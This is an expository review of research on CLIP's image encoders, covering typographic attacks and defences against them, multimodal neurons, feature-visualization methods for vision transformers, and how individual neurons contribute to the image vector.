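Goh and colleagues found that neurons in CLIP's ResNets respond strongly to written words, so they tested whether handwriting alone could fool the model. They stuck false handwritten labels on several common objects, including an apple, and the labels often changed the classification.

To measure how often the attack works, the researchers automated it with a program that wrote a word eight times on each picture, always in the same font and at the same arbitrary positions. In one example, the model's first guess for a picture of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" written on the picture, "pizza" came first at 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%.

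The researchers found effective words in two ways. First, they looked for neurons that seemed sensitive to a particular kind of text. For example, a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, and one that responds to waste containers also responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage". Second, they ran a brute-force search through ImageNet's category names for short names that worked as attacks, which produced "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library".

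Researchers tested whether added words mislead RN50x4, using a linear probe and 1,000 ImageNet images. The probe classified 74.2% of the images correctly before a program added the words.

| Text on the image | Target category | Where the idea came from | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | A neuron | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Category names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
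| "meow" | Siamese cat | A neuron | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | A neuron | 6.99% | 36.4% |

An attack succeeded only if it changed the probe's top prediction to the target category. The dollar signs changed the top prediction to "piggy bank" for 36.4% of the images, but the probe didn't necessarily classify the other 63.6% correctly. If the dollar signs made it classify a dog as a purse, the attack counted as a failure.

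The linear probe learned its categories from ImageNet photographs and uses no captions. So for the written word "trash" to produce the answer "waste container", it must cause some of the same activations as photographs of waste containers. Some of those photographs may show bins labelled "trash", so the probe could have learned part of the association from writing. That explanation is less likely for "meow" and Siamese cats.

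Goh and colleagues compare these errors with the Stroop effect in psychology. When people have to name the ink colour of a printed colour word, they are slower and make more mistakes if the word and ink conflict, such as "green" in red ink, than if they agree. The researchers had CLIP classify the same kind of pictures by colour, using zero-shot classification, and its error rate was very high. CLIP can't take longer over a difficult picture as a person can, because it performs the same calculation for every picture, so a conflict between word and colour can only show up as errors. This similarity in behaviour doesn't mean that people and CLIP make these mistakes for the same reason.

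The success rates in the table are for words that the researchers picked because they worked. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) tested a much larger set of 579 one-word category names on a vision transformer. They used a ViT-B/32 from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. They wrote each word at the same eight positions on 30,940 ImageNet images that the model had classified correctly. The model assigned fewer than 5% of the images to the written category for some words and more than 20% for others. This was zero-shot classification with a different encoder, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2021, but they suggest that "trash" is an unusually effective attack.

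Wang and colleagues also found that attacks work better when the image's vector is already fairly similar to the word's vector. For example, the word "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, changed the classification of a dragonfly. This makes sense if the writing shifts the image's vector towards the word's vector, since a smaller shift is enough when the two start out close.

### Photographs of labelled objects

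Three groups of researchers have published photographs of real objects with false written labels. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau released a set with *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (2022). Ilharco and colleagues released another with *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), which introduced the PAINT method. Both sets are small, so Azuma and Matsui made a third, RTA-100, with 1,000 photographs from 100 categories, for *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023).

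Azuma and Matsui tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on all three sets using zero-shot classification, with the object names and the words on the labels as the possible answers. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) later used the same sets in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* to test five OpenCLIP transformers trained on LAION-2B, from ViT-B/16 up to ViT-bigG/14.

| Photographs | Images | Accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 | Average accuracy of five OpenCLIP transformers |
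|---|---|---|---|
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 171 | 43.3% | 45.6% |
| PAINT | 110 | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 47.2% | 55.1% |

The newer transformers do slightly better, but they still get around half of the photographs wrong. They averaged 81.5% on ordinary images from a hundred ImageNet categories, but those are different images, so the difference in accuracy is only a rough guide to the effect of the labels. Azuma and Matsui likewise report results only for the labelled versions of the photographs, and some of the errors may involve objects that ViT-B/32 wouldn't have recognized anyway.

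Azuma and Matsui had a program write the name of a wrong category on each image in ten existing collections. The name appeared once, at a random position and in a random colour, which is a milder attack than eight copies of the same word. Even so, the accuracy of ViT-B/32 fell from 62.0% to 39.1% on ImageNet, from 87.4% to 59.0% on a collection of pet photographs, and from 58.7% to 21.0% on a collection of car images. The average over all ten collections fell from 61.6% to 34.6%.

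Azuma and Matsui also tested a ResNet in RegionCLIP, a system for finding objects in pictures. RegionCLIP's developers made its image encoder by training RN50x4 further. When Azuma and Matsui gave the system the correct outlines of the objects, so that it only had to name them, it scored 65.5 out of 100 on the standard COCO test. With a false word inside each outline, it scored 25.0. This ResNet therefore remained vulnerable after further training, but its results can't be compared with ViT-B/32's because the task, training and scoring were different.

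### Both backbones on the same photographs

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested 99 CLIP-style models, including OpenAI's ResNets and transformers, on the same 1,162 photographs, taken by nine people. Each photograph shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The set includes 660 kinds of objects and 206 words or short phrases, so it is much more varied than RTA-100.

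The researchers made two more versions of every photograph, one with the writing covered in the colour of the note and one with the word put back in a computer font. Because the scene is otherwise the same, any difference in accuracy between the versions must come from the writing.

The model chooses between only two labels, the name of the object and the word on the note. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so if accuracy is below 50%, the model is choosing the written word more often than the object. These are the results for three of OpenAI's encoders:

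| Encoder | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-L/14@336px | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |

All three models recognize nearly every object when there is no writing, but usually choose the written word when there is. Typed words mislead them even more often than handwritten ones, perhaps because they are easier to read. Among models with at least 90% accuracy on the clean photographs, the typed word also misled the model on average in about 95% of the photographs where the handwritten one did. This supports the earlier tests with computer-generated text, although they may slightly overstate the effect of real labels.

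OpenAI's transformers averaged 43.6% accuracy on images with handwritten words, and its ResNets averaged 35.8%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the transformers are more resistant. OpenAI trained all of these encoders on the same data, so the data can't explain the eight-point gap. But the encoders also differ in size, in the width of the images they take and in how finely they divide those images, and the individual results don't follow a simple order. ViT-L/14@336px, which differs from ViT-L/14 only by its extra training on larger images, scored six points lower than ViT-L/14 and also lower than RN50. The larger images may make small handwriting easier to read.

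If the average for transformers includes all four of OpenAI's models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 must have averaged about 50%. In that case, most of the advantage over the ResNets comes from the two smaller transformers, which have larger patches than the ViT-L models.

Other results in the study suggest that patch size matters. Among OpenCLIP's transformers trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 reached 74.7% with handwritten words and ViT-B/16 reached 69.2%. These two have the same number of layers and neurons, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of patch size. Patches 16 pixels wide instead of 32 give the encoder four times as many patches, which presumably lets it detect smaller letters. The pattern isn't perfect, since ViT-bigG/14 has smaller patches than either and reached 70.9%. Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and resistance.

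Training data can make a much larger difference than the eight points between the backbones. OpenCLIP's developers trained the same ViT-B/16 design on ten collections of images, and its accuracy with handwritten words ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. For ViT-L/14, accuracy was 40.1% with OpenAI's training data and 74.7% with CommonPool, a public collection. Comparing a ResNet from one developer with a transformer from another would therefore show very little about the backbone.

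### Is the list of labels to blame?

A model that has to choose between the labels "clock" and "taxi" cannot indicate that a picture shows a clock next to the word "taxi". *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that CLIP mislabels such pictures because the labels contain too little information, and that its image encoder can still tell the object and the writing apart.

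They took 500 ImageNet images and wrote the name of a random wrong category on each. For a cat with "dog" written on it, the short list of captions was:

- an image of cat
- an image of dog

The longer list also included:

- an image of cat with a word dog written on top of it
- an image of dog with a word dog written on top of it

The longer list of captions improved zero-shot results over the short list by 30% for the base-size CLIP model and by 58% for the large one, so part of the effect depends on the captions. CLIP's image encoder never sees the captions, so it produces the same vector for the picture with either list. If a better caption leads to the right answer, the vector must still contain information about the cat.

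But the longer list also makes the task much easier. Only one of its captions mentions both the cat and the word "dog", and writing that caption requires knowing what is written on the picture. This isn't possible for a system that has to classify pictures it has never seen. The number of labels doesn't seem to be the main problem, since the attacks also worked in 2021 with a thousand categories, and in Azuma and Matsui's ImageNet test. These lists lack a label for a picture of one thing with the name of another written on it.

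Cheng and colleagues go further and claim that the captions change where the image encoder attends. They base this on Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that contribute to a particular score. The maps for captions with "cat" highlighted the cat's face, while those for captions with "dog" highlighted the writing. But the maps differ because each one is computed from the score of a different caption, so they don't show a change inside the encoder.

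Azuma and Matsui's defence provides better evidence that the object is still present in the image's vector, because it doesn't require knowing the written word in advance. They left both encoders unchanged and learned a single artificial word, the "Defense-Prefix", to put in front of every category name. They trained this word on pictures with and without false text, by minimizing

L = −log p(correct label) + 3 · KL(p₀ ‖ p₁)

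The first term is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability for a picture with false text. In the second term, p₀ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for the same picture without the text, p₀ with the ordinary captions and p₁ with the artificial word added. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. This term penalizes changes to answers that didn't need correcting.

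Azuma and Matsui compared their method with two earlier defences, again using ViT-B/32. Materzyńska and colleagues apply a learned linear transformation to CLIP's output to separate what a picture shows from what is written on it. PAINT trains the image encoder on pictures with false text, then mixes the new weights with the original ones, in this comparison at 35% new and 65% original.

| Defence | Ordinary images | Images with computer-generated text | Photographs of labelled objects |
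|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The first two columns of results are averages over ten image collections, and the last is an average over the three sets of photographs. With the Defense-Prefix, accuracy on the photographs rose by almost 18 points although the image vectors did not change. The vectors must therefore at least partly distinguish a picture of a mouse from a picture with the word "mouse" on it. The ordinary caption "a photo of a mouse" matches both too well.

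Westerhoff and colleagues report something similar for LLaVA, a family of models that combine an image encoder, here OpenAI's ViT-L/14@336px, with a large language model. The largest version they tested chose the object in 84.8% of the photographs with handwritten words, compared with 33.9% for the original CLIP model with this encoder. However, LLaVA uses the encoder's patch tokens instead of its single final vector, and smaller versions did much worse. The result suggests that the encoder retains information about the object, but not that the final vector contains all of it.

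The short label lists exaggerate how completely the writing hides the object, but they don't create the vulnerability, because ordinary zero-shot classification compares a picture with a similar list of labels.

### Does the attack require multimodal neurons?

Goh and colleagues compared typographic attacks with adversarial patches, which are stickers designed by a computer to make a model misclassify whatever they are attached to. They thought typographic attacks were stronger because anyone who can write can carry them out without access to the model, but weaker because they "only work for models with multimodal neurons". If this were strictly true, every successful typographic attack on a vision transformer would show that the transformer has multimodal neurons.

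The 2021 study's ResNets had multimodal neurons and were vulnerable to the attacks, and the researchers found some effective words by examining those neurons. It is therefore plausible that the neurons contribute to the errors, but the study doesn't establish that they do. The researchers also found effective words by searching through category names without looking at any neurons, and they didn't test whether the attacks stop working when the neurons are switched off. To show that multimodal neurons are necessary, they would also have needed to rule out that a model could make the same errors in another way.

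An invented example shows why that is difficult. Encoder A has one neuron that responds to both pizzas and the written word "pizza". Encoder B has separate neurons for pizzas and for the word, and both add the same direction to the image's vector. Each encoder also has a neuron for dogs, which raises the score of the caption "dog".

| Picture | A: pizza neuron | B: pictured pizza | B: written "pizza" | Score for "pizza" (A and B) | Score for "dog" (A and B) |
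|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pizza | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A dog with the word "pizza" | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Both encoders classify the labelled dog as a pizza, although only A has a neuron that responds to both the food and the word. Their outputs are the same for every picture in the table, so these outputs cannot distinguish them. In a real transformer, the two parts could also be spread over many neurons and attention heads in different layers.

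Classifying a labelled image correctly also doesn't show that an encoder lacks multimodal neurons. If the dog neuron had an activation of 5 instead of 3, encoder A would classify the labelled dog correctly and still have its multimodal pizza neuron. The ViT-B/16 that classified 91.8% of Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs correctly could therefore have such neurons too.

A looser reading of the 2021 claim is easier to accept. For the word "pizza" to produce the answer "pizza", the model must have learned some connection between the written word and the label. In this sense, the attacks show that both of CLIP's backbones have learned to read some words, but they don't show where in the network this happens.

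Even the connection between the written word and the pictured object is less certain for the transformers than for the ResNets. All of the transformer tests described here used zero-shot classification, and the written word was usually one of the labels. CLIP's training directly rewards an encoder for giving both pictures of the word "taxi" and photographs of taxis vectors close to captions that contain "taxi", but the two kinds of pictures don't have to be close to each other. If both have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the caption, each is about 72.5 degrees away from it, so they can be up to 145 degrees apart, and the cosine similarity between them can be anything from −0.82 to 1.

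The linear probe that Goh and colleagues used on RN50x4 avoids this problem because it learned its categories from photographs, not captions. The same test on a vision transformer would show whether written words and photographs of the objects they name produce similar activations there too. It couldn't show whether any single neuron responds to both.

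## Can neurons in a CLIP vision transformer be visualized?

Researchers have produced recognizable pictures for neurons in the MLP layers of CLIP's vision transformers, including neurons for subjects as broad as death and music, but the same method failed on the attention layers. A clear picture doesn't show that a neuron is multimodal, since that depends on how the neuron responds to drawings and written names.

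### The method used on the ResNets

Feature visualization, which many papers call activation maximization, usually starts from random noise and takes hundreds of steps. Without any further constraint, the result is usually a noisy pattern that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything. Researchers therefore maximize something like

a(x) − λ R(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for the image x, R(x) is a penalty for unrealistic images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Many programs also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random during the process, so that the result doesn't depend on the exact position of a few pixels.

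One picture may not be enough for a neuron with several facets, as Goh and colleagues call the different kinds of stimulus that activate it. For their 2021 study they developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the picture towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. They collected images of the theme and trained a linear probe on the network's lower layers to distinguish them from ordinary images. They then maximized

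f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations for the image x, and f is the rest of the calculation, so the first term, f(g(x)), is the neuron's activation. In the second term, w contains the probe's weights, which are positive for activations typical of the theme. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) measures how much a small increase in each lower-layer activation would change the neuron's activation, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term is therefore larger when the image produces activations that are typical of the theme and also raise the neuron's activation.

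A simpler second term would be wᵀg(x), without the gradient. Suppose the theme is faces and three lower-layer activations detect smiles, noses and letters. The table shows how much the objective rises when each activation goes up by 1.

| Lower-layer activation | Probe weight | Effect on the neuron | Reward without the gradient | Reward with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
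| Noses | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Letters | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With the gradient, the program gets a reward only for drawing smiles, and not for drawing noses, which have no effect on this neuron. Goh and colleagues found that using the gradient gave far better pictures, and they believe this kind of filtering is the reason.

The method suits multimodal neurons because it can produce separate pictures of the faces and the writing that a neuron responds to. Its main limitation is that someone has to choose the themes, so it may miss a facet that nobody thought of.

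### Trouble with larger networks

Goh and colleagues found it "challenging" to make feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models, and say the reasons "remain unclear". Their article describes CLIP's image encoder as a ResNet, so this remark isn't evidence about transformers.

A later study, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023), suggests a possible reason, based on the frequencies in the pictures. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and colour and high frequencies for fine detail. The standard method, which dates from 2017, adjusts these waves instead of the pixels and amplifies the low frequencies. It worked on VGG, an older convolutional network, with about a dozen kinds of random transformation. Fel and colleagues report that it fails on newer networks,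 however many transformations are added.

Fel and colleagues used the standard method to visualize the thousand output units of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. On average, the pictures had much more high-frequency content than real photographs. They did not see this in VGG, and they suspect that amplifying the low frequencies no longer works when a network is too deep. Since the method also fails on a large ResNet classifier, the same problem may have affected the largest CLIP ResNets, but they didn't test any CLIP models.

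### Which parts of a transformer give clear pictures?

The first detailed attempt on CLIP's transformers came from Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*. To reduce a neuron's many activations to one number, they added up those at the image patches. At each step, their program made eight altered copies of the image and maximized

Σ_k [Σ_p a_p(x_k) − λ TV(x_k)]

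where x_k is the k-th copy, a_p is the neuron's activation at patch p, TV is total variation and λ is 0.00005. The program altered each copy in three ways:

- Jitter moved the image by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically.
- Colour shift rescaled the colour values by a random factor and added a random amount to each colour channel.
- Gaussian noise changed every pixel at random. Its standard deviation fell from 0.5 at the start to zero at the end.

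The program ran for 400 steps per picture, which took at most 90 seconds. Ghiasi and colleagues used the method on dozens of vision transformers, most of them image classifiers. They placed each picture next to the ImageNet images that activated the same neuron most strongly, and mapped where in those images the neuron was active. For example, the visualization of a layer-5 neuron in a ViT-B/16 classifier looked like gravel. The image that activated the neuron most strongly showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the neuron was active on the gravel but not on the lizard.

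Adding up the patches leaves out the class token, from which CLIP reads the image's vector. An experiment on the ViT-B/16 classifier suggests that this doesn't matter much in most layers. With the class token kept apart from the patches until the last layer, the network still classified 78.6% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.2% normally, so the patches carry most of the information until late in that network. After the last layer's attention step, however, only the class token can affect CLIP's output, so a picture based on the patches would show responses that the model never uses.

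The method failed on the keys, queries and values of the attention layers. An attention head compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to determine how much of each one's value to move to that token. In a ViT-B, each token has 768 numbers of each kind. The pictures for these numbers were mostly high-frequency patterns that nobody could interpret, while those for the MLP layers' hidden units, taken after the GELU, were much clearer.

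Ghiasi and colleagues think the difference arises because the network has to pack many concepts into 768 numbers, so each number helps represent several of them, whereas a layer's 3,072 hidden units leave enough room to keep concepts mostly separate. They compare the 768 numbers to the multimodal neurons of the 2021 study, but "polysemantic" would be a better term.

They offer crowding as a hypothesis, but their comparison doesn't isolate it. The hidden units outnumber the keys, queries and values, but they also come after a non-linearity. Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, so the argument from rotation applies to their coordinates, however many there are, as it does to those of the residual stream. Training the same transformer with only 768 hidden units in each MLP layer could separate the two explanations. If the pictures of those units were still clear,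 crowding would be a poor explanation.

One observation does favour crowding. When the researchers visualized the inputs of the attention layers, the images made rough sense in early layers but became less clear in deeper ones. They attribute this to early layers having fewer features to store. The argument from rotation doesn't predict this change with depth. However, the researchers did not count the features in each layer, and deep features may be harder to visualize for other reasons.

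In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) made pictures without optimization. They multiplied patches of real images by the network's first-layer filters and combined the results according to the attention weights. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the tokens, and the pictures leave out the MLP calculations, so the method doesn't show what a hidden unit responds to.

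### Neurons for death, music and views from above

Ghiasi and colleagues applied their method to CLIP transformers of the ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 designs. They describe five neurons in some detail:

| Proposed subject | Visualization | ImageNet images that activate the neuron strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Morbidity | Skulls and tombstones | Bloody weapons, zombies, skeletons |
| Music | A disco ball | Boomboxes, loudspeakers, a record player, a performer |
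| Adjoining images | Areas with sharp boundaries | Airport pictures side by side, an iPod taken apart step by step |
| "From above" | A scene from a high viewpoint | Photographs taken from a high viewpoint |
| Repeated objects | A crowd of people | Many copies of the same object, whatever it is |

The morbidity and music neurons are in layer 10 of 12, and the neuron for adjoining images is in layer 5. The morbidity and music neurons are the most interesting because they seem to respond to a topic, as many neurons in the ResNets do. A boombox and a disco ball, for example, have little in common visually, so a detector for a shape or texture would be unlikely to respond to both.

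The neuron for repeated objects shows why the researchers also needed real images. From the visualization alone, one would probably call it a crowd neuron. The ImageNet images suggest that it responds to more than people, and that repetition matters more than the kind of object. Faceted visualization, which steers pictures towards chosen themes, might have shown this directly, but Ghiasi and colleagues did not use it.

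They also compared CLIP's transformers with transformers trained only to classify images. In the classifiers they found neurons for single objects and common backgrounds, but none for broad categories such as music. They don't say how many neurons they inspected or what counts as a broad category, so this finding is an impression rather than a measurement. CLIP's training differed from the classifiers' in its images as well as in its use of captions.

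Ghiasi and colleagues connect some neurons with words in captions. They suggest, for instance, that one neuron detects the preposition "from above", and that the neuron for adjoining images may help with captions such as "before and after". Such neurons would be useful to a model that matches images with captions. But the "from above" neuron may instead respond to visual features that these photographs often share, such as the tops of things and the lack of a horizon. The researchers didn't measure whether activating the neuron raises the score of captions with "from above". This would be harder to measure than for a neuron in the last layer of a ResNet, because several layers lie between a layer-5 neuron and the output.

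None of this shows that the five neurons are multimodal. The supporting images all come from ImageNet, which consists mainly of photographs, and the researchers don't report testing any of these neurons on drawings or pictures of written words. They also show only seven of the ten most activating images for each of the morbidity and music neurons, so up to three of the top ten may not fit the label. A fairly easy test would be to render words such as "death", "funeral" and "pizza" as images and compare the morbidity neuron's activations, as Goh and colleagues did with dictionary words. Without such a test, the evidence supports calling the morbidity neuron a neuron for an abstract concept, but not a multimodal neuron.

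### Newer methods

Fel and colleagues designed a method called MACO to prevent the excess of high frequencies. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks and troughs lie. If r stands for the magnitudes and φ for the phases, then the image is

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together. MACO sets r to the average magnitudes of real photographs and keeps it there, so the program can change only φ. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize the phases because people recognize objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to optimize. The method needs only random crops and added noise, instead of a dozen transformations.

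To test it, they visualized 500 ImageNet categories with each method and gave the pictures to six other classifiers. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the six.

| Network visualized | Standard method | MACO |
|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2 | 20–64% | 82–97% |
| FlexiViT (a vision transformer) | 25–61% | 64–96% |
| ViT | 25–62% | 48–84% |

MACO was better on all three networks, though the improvement was smallest on the ordinary ViT. In an experiment with 174 people, participants looked at visualizations of an output unit and then guessed which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would activate it more. They guessed better with MACO than with the standard method, which was not significantly better than showing no visualization. They found the ViT harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

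These scores apply only to output units, whose subjects are known in advance. Fel and colleagues also show pictures for internal channels of FlexiViT but don't score them, and none of their networks is a CLIP model. MACO's fixed magnitudes could be a disadvantage for multimodal neurons. Black letters on a white page have a different mix of frequencies from an average photograph, so MACO may have trouble drawing them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the frequencies of natural images.

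They also found that less realistic pictures activated the network more. On FlexiViT, the pictures reached an average output of about 5 with both random crops and noise, and 11.7 with neither. A program that has to produce a natural-looking image is therefore not optimizing only for a neuron's activation.

Instead of maximizing the neuron's activation, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the generated image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of real images that activate the neuron strongly. The program sorts a channel's activations for the real and generated images and penalizes differences between values of the same rank. If a real photograph gives 0, 0, 1 and 7 at four positions, a picture that repeats the subject everywhere might give 7, 7, 7 and 7. Only the highest values match, so removing the repetitions reduces the penalty.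 For neurons inside the network, the program also gives more weight to the earlier activations that contribute to the neuron, which helps keep out irrelevant backgrounds.

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on several ImageNet classifiers, including two ViT-L models. They found that both MACO and the standard method produced repetitive patterns that were hard to interpret. Their own method produces clearer pictures, but it has to start with real images. If those are all photographs, the method has no drawings or written names to draw on, so the choice of images could determine whether a neuron appears multimodal.

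A generative model can make the pictures look even more natural. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a program that searches for a text prompt, passes it through CLIP's text encoder to an image generator, and measures how strongly the generated image activates chosen neurons in a classifier. Fel and colleagues object to using generative models here because one can't tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. Using this approach on CLIP's own image encoder would add a further complication, because the text encoder guiding the generator might have been trained together with it.

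The same kind of optimization can target combinations of neurons. *SALVE* (2025), for example, applies it to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A clear picture of such a feature shows that the network has a direction for a subject, but that direction may involve many neurons.

### Pictures from the whole encoder

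One can also generate an image to match a caption instead of a neuron. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) did this mainly with a ViT-B/16 in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*. Starting from noise, they maximized the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the caption's vector, with penalties for total variation and large pixel values. They applied random rotations, shifts, noise, and changes of scale and colour to the image. It began at 64 pixels wide and grew to 128 and then 224 pixels over 3,400 steps.

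The results are surprisingly detailed. The caption "Hugh Jackman" produced a picture in which Kazemi and colleagues could readily identify the actor, and "an interested person" produced someone with enlarged ears. The encoder could also combine subjects that had probably never appeared together in its training data, as in "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals". But the pictures sometimes confused who was doing what, and "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog.

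This is good evidence that the transformer represents the appearance of some famous people. CLIP recognizes written words, so a picture of the letters "Hugh Jackman" might also match the caption, but the encoder evidently responds to his looks as well. However, the viewers knew the caption, which makes a face easier to recognize. A stricter test would ask people to name the person without seeing the caption.

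Inversion doesn't show whether a Hugh Jackman neuron exists. The program uses the whole encoder and can raise the score through any combination of neurons and attention heads, so it could produce a good likeness of someone who has no dedicated neuron. Most of the people CLIP's ResNets recognize don't have one.

The pictures also show associations that the prompts don't mention. Kazemi and colleagues generated 100 images for "A successful student in university" and had another CLIP model classify them by gender. It labelled 98 as men. For the names of some actresses, an automatic filter flagged most of the images as sexual or otherwise unsuitable, in one case 94 out of 100. With a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B instead of OpenAI's data, the filter flagged 43 for the same name.

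The quality of the pictures seems to depend on the amount of training data. Kazemi and colleagues compared ResNet-50 CLIP models trained on 400 million, 15 million and 12 million captioned images, and the models trained on the two smaller collections gave poor pictures. The collections also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, it suggests that a model's training, and not only its backbone, can cause poor pictures.

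### Can a clear picture be misleading?

Activation maximization can produce both explanations of a network and images that fool it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses one framework for both purposes, on convolutional networks and vision transformers. We may therefore learn little about how a neuron responds to ordinary photographs from an image that activates it very strongly.

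Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's feature visualization can be unrelated to what the unit responds to in natural images. They added a small circuit to Inception v1 that detects whether the input is a natural image or a visualization in progress. The circuit passes on the unit's original activation for natural images and the activation of something else for visualizations. A unit that responds to feathers could then have a visualization that shows a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they used a different method to give all 512 units in a layer nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

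As far as anyone knows, nobody has tampered with CLIP in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues' check on an unmodified Inception v1 is more relevant. They visualized output units and compared how the resulting images and photographs activated earlier layers. On their scale, two photographs scored 1 on average if they showed the same category and 0 if they showed different ones. A visualization of a cat that activated the network like a photograph of a cat would score close to 1 in every layer. The visualizations scored near 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third.

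A visualization can therefore activate the right output unit through internal processing that differs from how the network normally processes photographs. It may correctly suggest "cat" and still be a poor guide to how the network recognizes cats. The test covers one convolutional network and one visualization method, so results could be better or worse for MLP neurons in CLIP's transformers. The same comparison would work for those neurons, using the images that activate a neuron most instead of photographs of a category.

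Geirhos and colleagues also prove that better optimization alone wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10 and that someone knows which images produce these two values. For any other image, they could guess 5 and never be wrong by more than 5. The proof shows that, without much stronger assumptions about the network, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because two neurons can have the same maximum and minimum but behave quite differently in between.

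For example, one neuron might have an activation of 10 for skulls and 8 for the written word "death", while another has 10 for skulls and 0 for the word. A perfect visualization would show a skull for both, although only the first responds to the word. The theorem is about what visualizations can guarantee, so it doesn't imply that they are usually wrong. Many visualizations of neurons in CLIP's ResNets matched the words and real images that activated the same neurons.

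Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other evidence, such as dataset examples. They add that even this combination isn't completely safe, since someone can manipulate a network so that its dataset examples are misleading too.

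## What does a single neuron contribute in a CLIP vision transformer?

A single neuron in one of CLIP's vision transformers acts mostly through attention heads in later layers. It noticeably changes the image's vector for only a small share of images, and it pushes the vector in roughly the same direction each time. Dataset examples and feature visualizations show only what activates a neuron, not these effects.

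The images that activate a neuron most strongly also account for only a small part of its effect. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of a ResNet-50 image classifier to zero in turn and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on every ImageNet validation image. On average, the 15 images that activated a channel most strongly accounted for 0.258% of its total impact, and the top 100 for 1.522%. One channel responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so its top images would have shown only the first of these roles. The measure adds up changes of every size, so thousands of tiny effects can outweigh a few large ones. The top 15 images still had almost nine times the average impact per image.

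In a transformer, a neuron's activation and its effect on the output can differ even more. An MLP neuron writes to whichever tokens activate it, but CLIP reads the image's vector from the class token alone. A strong response to one patch must therefore reach the class token before it can affect the output.

### Splitting the output into parts

The final state of the class token is a running sum, so one can split the image's vector into the contributions of individual layers. Leaving out normalization,

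y = P z + Σ P A_l + Σ P M_l

Here y is the image's vector, z is the class token's starting state, and A_l and M_l are what layer l's attention and MLP steps add to the class token. P is the projection at the end of the encoder. Each term is a direct contribution, which excludes any effect a layer has by changing the input to later layers.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) measured these contributions in three OpenCLIP transformers trained on LAION-2B in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. They mean-ablated all the MLP terms at once and tested zero-shot classification on ImageNet.

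| Encoder | Original accuracy | With average MLP terms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 points |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 points |

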